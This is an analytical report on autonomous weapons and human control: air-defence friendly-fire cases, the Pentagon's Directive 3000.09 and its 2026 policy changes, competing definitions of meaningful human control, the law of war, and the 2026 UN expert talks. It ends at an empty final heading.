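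Training on system failures has the strongest support among people who know the work, but that support doesn't come from measurements. The Defense Science Board recommended exercises with confusing situations and unbriefed surprises. The cadets' results are consistent with education helping, but no experiment described here compared a group trained on faulty advice with one that wasn't. The Army could supply a comparison by publishing how often crews in its tests caught wrong labels before and after the new training.

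### Would people do better without the software?

Crews also make mistakes that the computer did not suggest. Kahn and colleagues write that, aboard the Vincennes, Aegis correctly identified the airliner as civilian and the crew overrode it. That goes a little further than the Navy's inquiry, which found that the system's data were accurate but that people had assigned the identity. Either way, the crew contradicted accurate data, reporting a descent while the ship's equipment recorded a climb.

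The experienced air defence staff in the Navy studies held on to their first idea of what an aircraft was without pressure from a computer's label. Removing the automation would therefore not prevent this kind of error, and it would also leave the crew unable to fire at a ballistic missile in time.

A human check may still be useful despite this argument. Its value depends on whether the supervisor has different evidence from the machine and on how often the machine is wrong. A hypothetical supervisor might stop 60 per cent of wrongful shots but also block 10 per cent of correct ones.

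| Out of 100 shots the computer proposes | Wrongful shots stopped | Attackers spared by mistake |
|---|---|---|
| 20 are wrong | 12 | 8 |
| 1 is wrong | 0.6 | 9.9 |

In the first row, which is close to Patriot's 2003 record of two wrong engagements in 11, the supervisor prevents a lot of harm. In the second row, the same supervisor lets through about 16 attackers for every wrongful shot prevented. Whether that is justified depends on what the attackers would hit. Better software can make a human veto less useful unless the supervisor also gets better.

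Hawley accepts automatic fire against a large salvo of ballistic missiles, where a supervisor who intervenes too often could let some through. His early work on Patriot found the same mode unsuitable against aircraft. So it seems sensible to let the system fire automatically at missiles but require approval for aircraft.

A rule requiring human approval only for tracks labelled "aircraft" would depend on the system's own classification. It would not have protected the two aircraft that Patriot shot down in 2003, because both appeared on the screen as missiles. A force could instead require approval for any track at a speed and height that an aircraft could reach, unless there were less than 20 seconds to decide. That rule would have covered the Tornado if the Patriot crew had a minute, as the Ministry of Defence describes, but not if they had ten seconds, as Hawley says.

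## What do United States rules require before a weapon may choose its targets?

Outside nuclear weapons, no public United States policy requires a person to approve every shot, though the rules of engagement may require it in a particular operation. The Department of Defense issued the main policy, Directive 3000.09 on autonomy in weapons, in 2012 and revised it in 2023. The directive sets conditions for how the armed forces design, test and approve weapons that do some or all of the targeting themselves, but it bans no type of weapon.

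### Human judgment, and the missing "loop"

The directive's central requirement, for both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, is that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive does not define "appropriate". The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) quotes a 2018 government paper that calls the word flexible, because the right level can differ between weapons, kinds of warfare and functions of a single weapon. Judgment here means decisions about how, when, where and why to use a weapon, not manual control of it.

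The directive does not require a human "in the loop", meaning someone who selects or approves each target, and the phrase appears nowhere in its text. Many people believe it does, and a defence official told reporters so in June 2026, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. Horowitz (2025) explains in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* that his Pentagon office left the phrase out on purpose when it rewrote the directive. A separate 2022 policy does promise a human in the loop for nuclear weapons.

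Horowitz gives two examples of weapons that could meet the standard for human judgment. When a ship's crew puts a Phalanx gun in automatic mode, a commander has authorised its use to protect the ship, and a sailor has decided that the attack is too heavy to handle by hand. With a future missile that finds its own target after launch, a commander would have authorised the attack and an operator would have fired, although nobody could call the missile back.

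In both examples, people judge the overall situation but leave the assessment of each object to the machine. An officer who switched the base in the earlier examples to automatic would be exercising judgment about the raid, but not about jet C, whose transponder might fail a minute later.

### Testing, and testing again after a change

Developers must test a weapon under realistic conditions, against an enemy who adapts and takes countermeasures. The weapon must complete its attacks within the time, area and other limits that its commander intended, and if it can't, it must stop or ask an operator. Its controls must make clear which actions the operator has to perform and which the system will perform. Such controls were needed in April 2003, when an officer ordered the Patriot launchers to "ready" without realising that the battery would then fire by itself.

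After a weapon enters service, the armed forces must also test changes to it to check that the changes have not weakened critical safety features. Even a small change can matter, as in the example of jet C, where changing the assumed rate of transponder failure moved an interceptor from the enemy missile to the friendly jet.

DOT&E, the Pentagon's weapons testing office, would largely decide how much testing such a change gets. The directive calls for extra tests of each new or revised "operating state", and possibly of the whole system if a change affects how it moves between states, such as from standby to automatic fire. A new failure rate does not create a new state, so it might get only a simulated check. The check would reveal the danger if the simulation included a friendly jet whose transponder had failed.

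The services must also watch for changes in a weapon's surroundings, even when its software stays the same, and decide when those changes call for more tests. This matters because a system may do well only in familiar settings, as Shaya's radar classifier did.

Software that learns makes the rule harder to follow. The Congressional Research Service notes that a weapon would have to be tested again if machine learning changed how it operates. A program that kept learning in the field would therefore need repeated testing. Developers must also show that they can quickly reprogram a weapon to correct bad behaviour. A unit that finds its drones attacking the wrong vehicles will want the correction that day, but the directive gives no timetable for reconciling quick fixes with retesting.

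### Which weapons need senior approval

Some autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The Pentagon's policy chief and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews, joined by the research chief for the first and the acquisition chief for the second. Among other things, they check the legal review, the training and the test results, and whether the design and planned use account for risks to "non-targets".

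Applied to weapons like those in earlier sections, the rules appear to give these results:

| Weapon | Senior approval? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Missile battery that fires only at targets an operator has selected | No | It is semi-autonomous |
| Phalanx in automatic mode, defending a crewed ship from missiles | No | The exemptions cover supervised local defence against objects |
| Non-lethal weapon that disables equipment without striking it | No | The exemptions cover it even without supervision |
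| Supervised sentry gun that can fire at people by itself | Yes | The exemption for supervised defence does not extend to people |
| Drones that hunt for any tank in an area | Yes | They select their own targets, and not for local defence |

The exemption for semi-autonomous weapons applies only if neither the makers nor the users intend the weapon to act autonomously in any mode. A gun like the Super aEgis II, with its two automatic modes, would probably need approval even if the buyer planned to use only the password-protected mode. Commanders also need approval before using or modifying an exempt weapon in a way that falls outside the exemption.

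The exemption for supervised defence covers the weapons with the worst American record, Patriot and Phalanx, which have both hit friendly forces while in automatic mode. Horowitz defends the exemption by arguing that such weapons have existed for decades and that ordinary reviews are enough to make them safe. Patriot's history weakens that argument, because ordinary tests had exposed the software's labelling errors before 2003 and the Army sent the batteries to war anyway. If senior officials had reviewed the system, they might have insisted on a repair or accepted the risk as the Army did.

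An approved weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, mission, surroundings or targets "substantially differ" from what the officials approved. Whether a difference is substantial is a matter of judgement. The deputy secretary of defence can waive the reviews in cases of urgent military need.

Outsiders can't tell how the reviews work in practice. A Pentagon spokesperson said in 2019 that no weapon had yet been required to go through one, according to Human Rights Watch. *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (DefenseScoop, 2023) reports that officials have since declined to discuss individual weapons. Congress may know more, because laws listed by the Congressional Research Service require the Pentagon to report each year until 2029 on the autonomous weapons it has approved and deployed, and to notify Congress of any waiver.

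### When the chosen tanks scatter

The operator of a semi-autonomous weapon may select a "specific target group" instead of single targets. Just Security describes a case in which a brigade launches a swarm of drones at a tank formation that its scouts saw 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks have scattered to find cover by the time the drones arrive. The definition does not settle whether the drones may then search for the tanks one by one.

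A tank driving at 30 km/h could be 10 km away after 20 minutes, so the search area might exceed 300 square kilometres. Suppose the drones find nine tanks there. Six belong to the formation the operator selected, two belong to another enemy unit and one is friendly. Software that recognises tanks might treat all nine alike. Attacking the two tanks from the other enemy unit may well be lawful, but no operator selected them, and the friendly tank is an unauthorized target.

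If the drones' instruction is in effect "any tank in this area", they are attacking a general class of targets, not a specific group. The swarm would then have changed from a semi-autonomous weapon to an autonomous one in mid-flight, without any change to its hardware or software. Just Security says that such a search would arguably break the chain of human judgment, and that it is unclear whether the commander who approved the launch would be responsible for an unlawful strike.

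Under the directive, a missile that locks on after launch counts as semi-autonomous if its crew follows procedures that make it as likely as possible that only selected targets will be in view when its seeker switches on. No crew could meet that standard over a search area of 300 square kilometres. The directive also requires a weapon to stop or get further instructions from its operator when it can't keep within its commander's intentions. This suggests the drones should call off the search, at least where jamming has cut the radio link. But if the commander had set a wide area and a long search time at the start, the drones would still be within their limits.

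Designers could tie the operator's choice to individual tracked targets. If a surveillance drone follows six tanks continuously, those six stay selected, and a tank that drops out of view is deselected until an operator selects it again. This would spare the friendly tank unless the software mixed up two tanks. It would also let some real targets escape and require surveillance that the brigade may not have.

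### An update that has not appeared

The June 2026 White House memorandum set a deadline of 3 September for a new version of the directive, followed by yearly reviews. It gives few instructions about the content. The update should ensure that AI systems respect the chain of command, and it should fit a wider policy of adopting AI faster while keeping it reliable and "controllable", meaning that people can monitor and correct it. The memorandum does not mention levels of human judgment or specify who should select targets.

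No new version appears to have become public by early December, three months after the deadline. The Pentagon might have issued one without publishing it, but a 2023 law requires the defence secretary to tell the defence committees of Congress within 30 days of any change to the directive.

In April the Pentagon approved a new edition of a related document, its targeting doctrine, without announcing it. The doctrine sets out the official procedures for deciding what to attack. It is not classified, but the Pentagon has not released it, and the public knows about it through Bloomberg, whose reporters reviewed it. A new chapter on the future describes a move from systems in which a person starts each action to ones "where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It adds that the speed of war may require completely autonomous systems.

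The same doctrine warns against relying too much on AI without human oversight, and it keeps commanders responsible for obeying the law of war. It also calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines but does not provide them.

The Pentagon told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that its AI does not select or strike targets by itself. This describes present practice, so it doesn't contradict the doctrine chapter, which describes a possible future. But the answer doesn't specify which decisions are critical. A Phalanx in automatic mode selects targets by itself, so the claim about AI holds only if the Pentagon does not count the gun's software as AI.

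Congress could settle some of this by law. The Senate committee's version of the annual defence bill would forbid the military to use AI to plan attacks without "appropriate levels of human judgment", NOTUS reports. That phrase comes from the directive, and the bill doesn't specify what such judgment would involve. The bill would also turn some of the directive's testing rules into law and require the Pentagon to report incidents involving autonomous weapons. The House version is less detailed and defers more to the Pentagon, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*.

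Neither bill had become law by mid-November. The House passed its bill in July by 216 votes to 212, while the Senate failed to open debate on its own bill. Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026), a law firm's briefing, reports that staff were negotiating a compromise and that both bills expire if Congress has not finished by 3 January 2027.

### Pressure to move faster

Rules on testing need people to carry them out. In October the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, published a review of ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Some of the ten identify targets automatically and others process surveillance or help with tactical decisions. The GAO asked one official from each project how the team followed the department's guidelines on responsible AI, which date from 2021. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't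 always followed, report shows* gives the main answers:

- Six officials said their teams had identified risks in using the project in operations.
- Four said the project's requirements did not match the guidelines.
- Three did not know whether anyone would keep monitoring the project after deployment.

The numbers are small, the officials were describing their own projects, and some projects were at an early stage. Most teams had at least begun to follow the guidelines, which are not binding. The answers about monitoring are the most worrying, because the directive requires monitoring for weapons with autonomous functions. The news report does not identify which of the ten projects count as weapons.

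In February, the office that teaches the guidelines had filled three of its ten authorised posts, and the GAO thought it was unlikely to fill the rest. The GAO recommended that the Pentagon address the staffing and define the office's duties more clearly. The Pentagon accepted both recommendations but had carried out neither by 22 October. When Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth set out his priorities in January, he said that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment".

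Hegseth's orders on defence against drones apply the same reasoning. *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) reports that his memo dated 5 November told officials to record any delay or refusal of a request to use counter-drone equipment as a "risk of inaction" and to report it to the task force that runs the effort. The memo corrects one from late September, which set a target of about ten days for legal reviews and barred the services from repeating a safety review of the same system for the same use unless a material change created a new risk. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* reports that the September memo also told commanders to weigh the risk of delay together with the risk of using the equipment.

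The September memo does not change the rules on when a unit may use counter-drone weapons, according to the department's announcement, reprinted in The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*. Refusals can also lead to deaths, as the one that left Tower 22 with only jamming may have done.

But an official who refuses a request now has to explain the refusal in writing, while one who approves it does not appear to have to explain the approval. As after the attack on the Stark, this makes the harm from holding back easier to see than the harm from firing wrongly.

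Reusing old safety reviews also carries a risk that varies by location. Suppose a system wrongly marks 1 per cent of harmless aircraft as hostile drones. At a remote base that two aircraft pass each day, it makes this error about once every 50 days. At a base near a city, with 200 aircraft a day, it makes the error twice a day. Because the equipment and purpose are the same, someone has to argue that the busier sky is a material change, and each day spent arguing may be counted as a risk of inaction.

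Hegseth also wants a single military organisation for drones and robots, Autonomous Warfare Command, which he announced on 30 September. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that a memo of 30 November schedules the nomination of a commander by 7 January 2027 and a first working version of the command by 1 October 2027. The memo describes the command's mission as quickly building and sustaining cheap unmanned forces, with nothing about how such weapons should choose targets.

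The command is still a plan, and Greenberg Traurig's *Pentagon Seeks To Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* (2026) says that some of the command's intended powers may need action by Congress. The office preparing it can already influence testing priorities, funding and purchases. This influence could help if the office pays for better tests, but the same people would also be responsible for meeting the deadlines.

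The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, concerns who may set limits on military AI. Anthropic supplied its models to the Pentagon's classified networks, but its chief executive, Dario Amodei, insisted that the technology was not yet reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons and that people should make the final decision to use force. This is stricter than the directive, which lets officials approve such weapons. In January Hegseth ordered new conditions for companies that supply AI models, and by February the dispute was open. The June memorandum supports the Pentagon's position. It requires agencies to ensure that no company can block, disable or secretly alter an AI system that the forces depend on, and to end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate the policy, though waivers of up to a year are allowed. The law firm Crowell & Moring reads this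 as aimed at suppliers that want to limit how the government uses their products (*National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI*, 2026), although the memorandum names no company.

### How much does the standard constrain?

Horowitz makes the fullest case for the flexible standard. He argues that a rule requiring a person to control each weapon throughout an attack would rule out missiles that forces have used for decades, since crews can't override many of them after launch. It would also make drones useless wherever an enemy can jam their radio links, as he expects in a war in the Pacific. A flexible standard can require more human judgment where the task is harder. Software can recognise a warship on the open sea fairly well, but Horowitz thinks it is much harder to show that a weapon can tell whether a particular person is a combatant. He expects an autonomous tank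 to need close oversight for the same reason. He argues that in each case a commander who authorised the force remains accountable for it.

He is defending his own office's work, and his main example is weaker than he suggests. He writes that ships have used the Phalanx safely for decades but leaves out the rounds that hit the battleship Missouri. Still, the gun has had few accidents since it entered service in 1980. The evidence on supervision also supports part of his argument, because a person with 12 seconds to check a sea-skimming missile adds little.

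Human Rights Watch thinks the directive constrains too little. In a review of the 2023 text, written with a Harvard law clinic, it objects that the directive does not establish what level of judgment is appropriate or who decides, allows waivers, and covers only the Department of Defense, not the CIA or border police. The wording has also softened. The 2012 version required measures to "ensure" that weapons were robust enough to minimise failures, while the 2023 version asks for "sufficient confidence". Human Rights Watch would instead ban some weapons outright, including autonomous weapons that target people, and require "meaningful human control" over the rest, a standard that many governments now support.

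Human Rights Watch worries that the new definition of an unintended engagement covers only force aimed at the wrong target. But the definition still includes unacceptable collateral damage, so hitting a missile and then a crowded ship behind it would probably still count. The review also credits the 2023 version with an improvement, the requirement that weapons keep within a geographic area. The secrecy of the senior reviews is harder to excuse. If officials have refused or delayed even one weapon, publishing that would show that the process can stop something.

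Neither approach would clearly have saved the crew of the British Tornado, because a person did approve that shot, relying on a wrong label. The directive's testing rules address the cause more directly, but they would have helped only if someone with the authority to keep the batteries out of service or restrict their automatic functions had read the test results and acted on them.

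## What does meaningful human control mean, and what have states agreed?

"Meaningful human control", the standard that Human Rights Watch and many governments want, is meant to require more than a person's approval of each shot. States have not agreed on a definition, and the main proposed definitions lead to different conclusions about a system that reorders its own target list.

### Where the phrase came from

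The British campaign group Article 36 introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" in 2013, in a paper on the UK government's policy on autonomous weapons. It called for such control over individual attacks. The group later explained the word "meaningful" with two cases it thought almost everyone would reject. In one, a machine uses force with no human control. In the other, a person presses a fire button whenever a computer prompts them, without understanding the situation.

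Heather Roff and Richard Moyes filled in the idea in a 2016 briefing paper for the group. They wrote that control needs:

- technology that is predictable, reliable and transparent
- accurate information for the user about the intended outcome, the technology and the surroundings
- human judgement and action in time to matter, including a chance to intervene
- accountability for the result

A crew that approves the top track in the threat table without knowing why it ranks first lacks the information that meaningful human control requires. The Patriot crews of 2003 are an example, since nobody had told them that the software sometimes mistook aircraft for missiles.

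The phrase "individual attacks" is harder to apply. Suppose 20 missiles approach a base, and an officer switches the battery to automatic for the whole raid. The software reorders the targets at every radar update and fires 20 interceptors. If the raid counts as one attack, that single decision covers it, but if each launch is an attack, the officer has to make 20 decisions, perhaps in a minute. The law of war defines attacks as acts of violence against the adversary, in offence or defence, but doesn't specify how large a single attack is.

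### The Red Cross's limits

In 2021 the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the Geneva Conventions and advises states on the law of war, proposed banning autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects nobody can predict well enough. For other autonomous weapons, it proposed limits on the types of target, on the duration, area and scale of use, and on the situations in which they are used, for example only where there are no civilians. People would also have to supervise the weapon and be able to intervene or switch it off in time.

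The limit on target types would allow only "military objectives by nature", such as tanks, warships, missiles and military radars. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) explains why with the example of a civilian bus. The bus is a lawful target while it is carrying soldiers, but if it goes back to carrying only civilians before the weapon strikes, it is protected again even though it looks the same.

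Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance each hour that a bus in military use returns to civilian use. If a weapon strikes the bus 20 minutes after the last human check, there is about a 3.5 per cent chance that the bus is protected by then. After six hours the chance is 47 per cent. A tank seldom becomes civilian, so limiting a weapon to targets like tanks makes a long search less dangerous.

Within such limits, a system could reorder its list at any time. The limits determine what can be on the list, and the order determines which attackers the defence stops first. But a limit on target types works only if the classification is right. The Patriot listed the Tornado as a missile, which is a military objective by nature. A limit on area doesn't depend on classification. If commanders had barred the battery from firing into the approach path of the jet's home base, it could not have shot the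 jet down there, but it could not have stopped a real missile on that path either.

The ICRC objects to weapons that target people on practical grounds as well as on principle. It finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which such weapons would not risk unlawful attacks, including on wounded or surrendering soldiers. It also expects police forces, armed groups and criminals would get hold of them. Under its proposal, an automatic SGR-A1 would be unlawful even in a closed zone with no civilians.

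### Reasons and responsibility

The most influential theoretical account is *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), by the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven. It adapts a theory of free will in which people control their actions if the actions respond to reasons and come from a process that is their own. The paper turns these two requirements into conditions for human control of a weapon.

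The tracking condition requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts in its environment. The tracing condition requires that, for any outcome, at least one person in the chain of design and use understands both what the system can do and that others can rightly hold them responsible for its effects.

Jet C's silence is a reason for some suspicion, so it is relevant to the software's ranking. But the flight schedule gave the officer who marked the jet "do not attack" a better reason to spare it. A rule does better on tracking than a penalty because it makes the firing order follow the officer's reason, whereas a high score can outweigh a penalty. This holds as long as the officer has identified the aircraft correctly.

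The tracing condition is harder to meet. An engineer may know how often the software misreads a silent transponder, a planner may know the flight schedule, and the officer who selects automatic mode may know neither. Nobody needs to predict every change in the ranking, but someone with authority over the weapon should know what could put a friendly aircraft at the top. It isn't clear that anyone at the Patriot batteries knew this in 2003.

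On this account, meaningful human control doesn't depend on whether an operator is present. A missile that nobody can call back could be under such control if it strikes only what its commander had good reason to strike, while a battery might not be, even if its crew approves every shot. The ICRC's limits would instead require supervision in every case.

However, the two conditions don't set a threshold for passing. No system responds to every relevant reason, and people's reasons can conflict, as when a base commander wants to stop every missile and a returning pilot wants the battery to wait. A force could still test part of the tracking condition by simulating 1,000 friendly jets returning with failed transponders and counting how many the software assigns an interceptor to, but someone would have to decide how many such errors are acceptable.

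### The legal duties

The law of war applies to autonomous weapons whether or not states write new rules for them. Its main duties for attacks are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions. The United States, Israel and Türkiye have not joined the protocol, but many of its rules bind them as customary law.

- **Distinction.** Forces must tell civilians from combatants and civilian objects from military objectives, and may direct attacks only at the military ones. If there is doubt about whether a person is a civilian, the protocol presumes that they are.
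- **Proportionality.** Forces may not launch an attack if they expect it to cause civilian harm that would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage they anticipate.
- **Precautions.** Those who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify the target, and must choose weapons and methods that keep civilian harm as low as they can.
- **Cancellation.** Forces must cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or has special protection, or that the civilian harm would be excessive.

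These duties bind states and people, so lawyers ask whether the people who launched the weapon met them when they knew that its list would change after launch.

Proportionality is the hardest to build into a ranking. Suppose drone A is over open ground and in 40 seconds will be over a crowded market. In the earlier example, its score rises only from 0.12 to 0.15 in that time, because it is closer, while the harm from shooting it down could rise from nothing to several deaths. Shooting might still be lawful if the drone would otherwise hit a hospital, but the score doesn't include the market or the hospital, and reordering the list can't correct for that.

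Software could cancel an attack faster than a person could, for example by dropping jet C from the list as soon as its transponder starts working again. The law is less clear when the evidence reaches only the software. The duty to cancel applies when the target's status "becomes apparent", but the protocol, written in the 1970s, does not specify whether that status can be apparent to a machine that nobody is watching. If it can't, a force could avoid the duty by removing the operator. A sensible reading would hold the force responsible for anything its own sensors had recorded in time to cancel the attack.

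How much checking is feasible depends on the time available. A ship's crew with 56 seconds to spare can be legally required to check more than a crew with 12. A force that buys a better early-warning radar therefore takes on a stricter duty to verify.

### Could machines obey the law better than people?

Ronald Arkin, an American roboticist, argued in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010) that a robot has no need to protect itself, so it can hold fire when it isn't sure of a target. He also argued that robots don't act out of fear or anger, can combine data from many sensors faster than a person, and could avoid the "scenario fulfillment" that misled the crew of the Vincennes.

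That case partly supports him, because the ship's computers had recorded the airliner's climb correctly. Russia has claimed similar benefits. Its delegate said in September that autonomous weapons could considerably reduce harm under the law of war, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*, a transcript of a preparatory meeting.

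But Arkin's advantages depend on what designers build. Air defences protect themselves and the people around them, and designers set them to fire on weaker evidence as an attack gets closer. Software can also have its own version of scenario fulfillment. For example, a system that counts the same silent transponder twice can rate a friendly jet as almost certainly hostile. Armed forces seldom publish the figures that could show whether machines make fewer errors than people.

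*Crunch Time on Killer Robots* (2023), by Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, argues that machines can't read people. Recognising surrender may depend on tone of voice, facial expression, body language or local custom, and the clinic thinks that machines programmed in advance will miss unexpected behaviour. This argument was stronger before AI models learned to interpret pictures and speech. It also applies to human operators who are too far away, since someone viewing a heat image of a person 2 km away at night can't see a facial expression either. The argument is a good reason to get closer or wait, whether a person or a machine is deciding.

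Other replies don't depend on error rates. Stop Killer Robots, an international coalition of campaign groups, argues that no algorithm can recognise a human being as a bearer of rights and dignity, so only people can justifiably decide to end a life. On this view, a machine that killed fewer civilians would still wrong the people it killed. Opponents can answer that a land mine or an artillery shell doesn't recognise its victims either, and that the families of civilians a better machine would have spared also have a strong claim. The two sides disagree about whether the way a force decides to kill can itself be wrong, or whether only who dies matters.

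The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in *Killer Robots* (2007) that if a machine chooses its own targets in ways nobody can predict, it is unfair to blame the programmer or the commander, and pointless to punish the machine. One answer is that a commander who knowingly uses an unpredictable weapon is reckless, and courts already punish recklessness. This answer works less well when the commander had no way of knowing, for example because of a software fault nobody told them about. Stop Killer Robots (2026) concludes that meaningful responsibility is possible only with meaningful human control. The US standard of human judgment takes nearly the opposite approach, since the commander who authorises the force remains accountable even if a machine selects the targets.

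#### What air defences have made normal

Ingvild Bode and Tom Watts argue in *Meaning-less Human Control* (2021) that military practice has already settled part of the debate, for the worse. They examined 28 air defence systems and several shootdowns, including those by the USS Vincennes and Patriot batteries. As armed forces automated identification, ranking and firing, they left operators with a small but very difficult job. Over decades, the forces came to treat this as acceptable supervision, without any public debate about it.

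On one view, an operator needs three things to exercise meaningful control: an understanding of how the system selects targets, enough knowledge of the surrounding situation, and the ability to question the system's output. Experiments and the history of the Patriot missile system suggest that people supervising such systems often lack at least one of these.

Bode and Watts chose to study accidents, so their cases can't show how often supervision works on an ordinary day. The claim that the standard has fallen also needs evidence that it was once higher. The Army's early guidance against using Patriot in automatic mode is some evidence, but the Army changed it because ballistic missiles left too little time for a person to add much. Bode and Watts's argument is most convincing where forces treat a practice they accepted for missile defence as a precedent for weapons that attack vehicles or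 people. Horowitz reasons in a similar way when he defends the US standard by starting from the Phalanx and going on to missiles that find their own targets.

### What the UN experts agreed

States negotiate on autonomous weapons mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 member states. Its protocols restrict weapons such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Members decide by consensus, so any one can block a proposal. A group of government experts spent 2024 to 2026 drafting "elements of an instrument", a text that could later become a treaty or something weaker. The group adopted the final version by consensus on the night of 4 September 2026.

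The group first had to define the weapons. GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the draft of December 2025, covers systems that can identify, select and engage a target without an operator's intervention in those tasks. According to a United Nations transcript, the chair, Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, explained that the later wording is based on a system's capabilities rather than its designers' intentions. A Patriot battery or a Super aEgis II would therefore seem to be covered even if its crew approved every shot. Under United States rules, intended use matters as well.

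The definition leaves out weapons that attack a "specific group of targets" chosen by people. The chair said this meant a group that the attackers had themselves determined, such as a particular formation. The definition covers a system that picks its targets from a category, so a swarm that searches for "any tank in this area" after the chosen formation has scattered would be an autonomous weapon.

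Some delegations thought this still left a loophole. In an earlier debate, transcribed in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), Ireland argued that an operator's assessment of a target gets worse the longer the weapon operates. Bangladesh wanted to write "a group of specific targets", so that a person would have to choose each member of the group. In the tank example, Bangladesh's wording would protect the friendly tank if the software kept track of the six tanks correctly. The chair kept his own wording and put his explanation on the record.

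#### Comparing the texts

The main dispute was over what people must do once a weapon meets the definition. The table compares the December draft, the July 2026 draft as described in the ICRC and Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026), and accounts of the version the group agreed.

| Subject | December 2025 | July 2026 | Agreed in September 2026 |
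|---|---|---|---|
| What human judgement and control must ensure | Compliance with international law, especially the law of war | The same | Compliance with the law of war |
| Predictable and reliable operation | Not mentioned, though users must be able to anticipate the effects | Required, along with traceability and explainability | Removed |
| Human assessment | A person assesses the legal obligations, with regard for ethics | The same | Ethics removed and, reportedly, a human check of targets that AI has identified |
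| Changes to the mission | The system may not significantly change its own mission parameters | Only a person may change target and mission parameters | Absent, according to France |

IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards*, an Indian news agency's summary of a Washington Post report, attributes the last-day deletions to the United States and Russia. Their diplomats, with about ten legal experts each, reportedly spent nearly 15 hours revising the text behind closed doors. The Post relied on documents and three people familiar with the talks, and neither government responded to its questions. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) also names the two countries, and Austria said in open session that a few delegations had brought fundamental changes at the last minute.

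The December draft did not contain the words "predictable" and "reliable", and the chair acknowledged on 3 September that some delegations did not regard such terms as agreed concepts in the law of war. 谭 (2026), in *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款*, a report for China's state news agency, points out that several provisions of the Pentagon's own directive resemble the deleted ones. Washington may therefore have objected less to the ideas than to an international text that other states could hold it to.

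The deletion still changes what the text requires. When presenting the final report, the chair said that it requires people to be able to understand a weapon's use and expected effects in different circumstances. Patriot in 2003 would have met a requirement that somebody understand it, since its testers knew about the labelling errors, but not a requirement that it be reliable.

The limit on changing mission parameters was the clause most relevant to a system that reorders its own list. Even the stricter July wording would probably have allowed ordinary reordering, because moving a track from third to second changes no parameter. It would have prohibited software from deciding for itself to start firing at a new class of target or outside its area. A change of label falls between these cases. When jet C goes from "friend" to "unknown" and the rule that protected it no longer applies, the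 system can fire at an aircraft it could not fire at before, even though no parameter has changed.

The December draft refers to "context-appropriate human judgement and control" and does not use the word "meaningful". Human Rights Watch had urged states to put "human" before both "judgement" and "control". Delegates describing the agreed text use the phrase "control and human judgment". This wording could let a state count a timer or a fixed boundary as control, with human judgment coming earlier. Italy's delegate said that people exercise human judgment and control "directly or indirectly".

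### Why states disagree

Delegates gave most of their reasons at the September preparatory meeting. Russia said that existing law fully covers these weapons, that it saw no convincing case for new restrictions, and that each state should choose its own forms of human control. India warned against stigmatising new technology and holding back legitimate research, and noted that countries face different security threats. Türkiye said in a statement for the record that the text creates no new legal standard and doesn't require constant direct control. It opposes using the text as a step towards a binding treaty.

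The United States praised the consensus and did not reject an instrument outright. It said that the group needed more time on how existing rules apply and on when a modified weapon needs a new legal review, and suggested that states voluntarily share information about their practice. Asharq Al-Awsat's *States Reach Agreement at Autonomous Weapons Talks in Geneva* reports that Washington and Moscow prefer national guidelines to binding international rules. Reuters reporter Le Poidevin writes that the United States formally approached at least six governments to seek support for its position on the draft.

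Austria argued that more discussion would not settle the open questions, and that separate national interpretations could undermine the law. Brazil, Ireland and several African states wanted a treaty to guarantee meaningful human control. States between these groups put unity first. The United Kingdom, Japan and South Korea wanted to continue in the CCW with the major military powers present, and China called for a mandate that all sides could accept. France was ready to negotiate but would accept less if others were not. Their concern for unity is reasonable, because a treaty without the countries that build most of these weapons would not cover many of the weapons.

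Each position has a weakness. If existing law is enough, as Russia says, it's hard to see the harm in writing down that weapons should be predictable, since nobody can limit a weapon's effects without some ability to predict them. Supporters of a treaty haven't agreed on what control means during a missile attack that leaves 12 seconds to decide. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, the chair raised a version of this problem in 2025 when he asked delegations whether the law always requires direct control while a weapon selects and engages targets. Türkiye says it doesn't, and the agreed text allows that reading.

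### The November compromise

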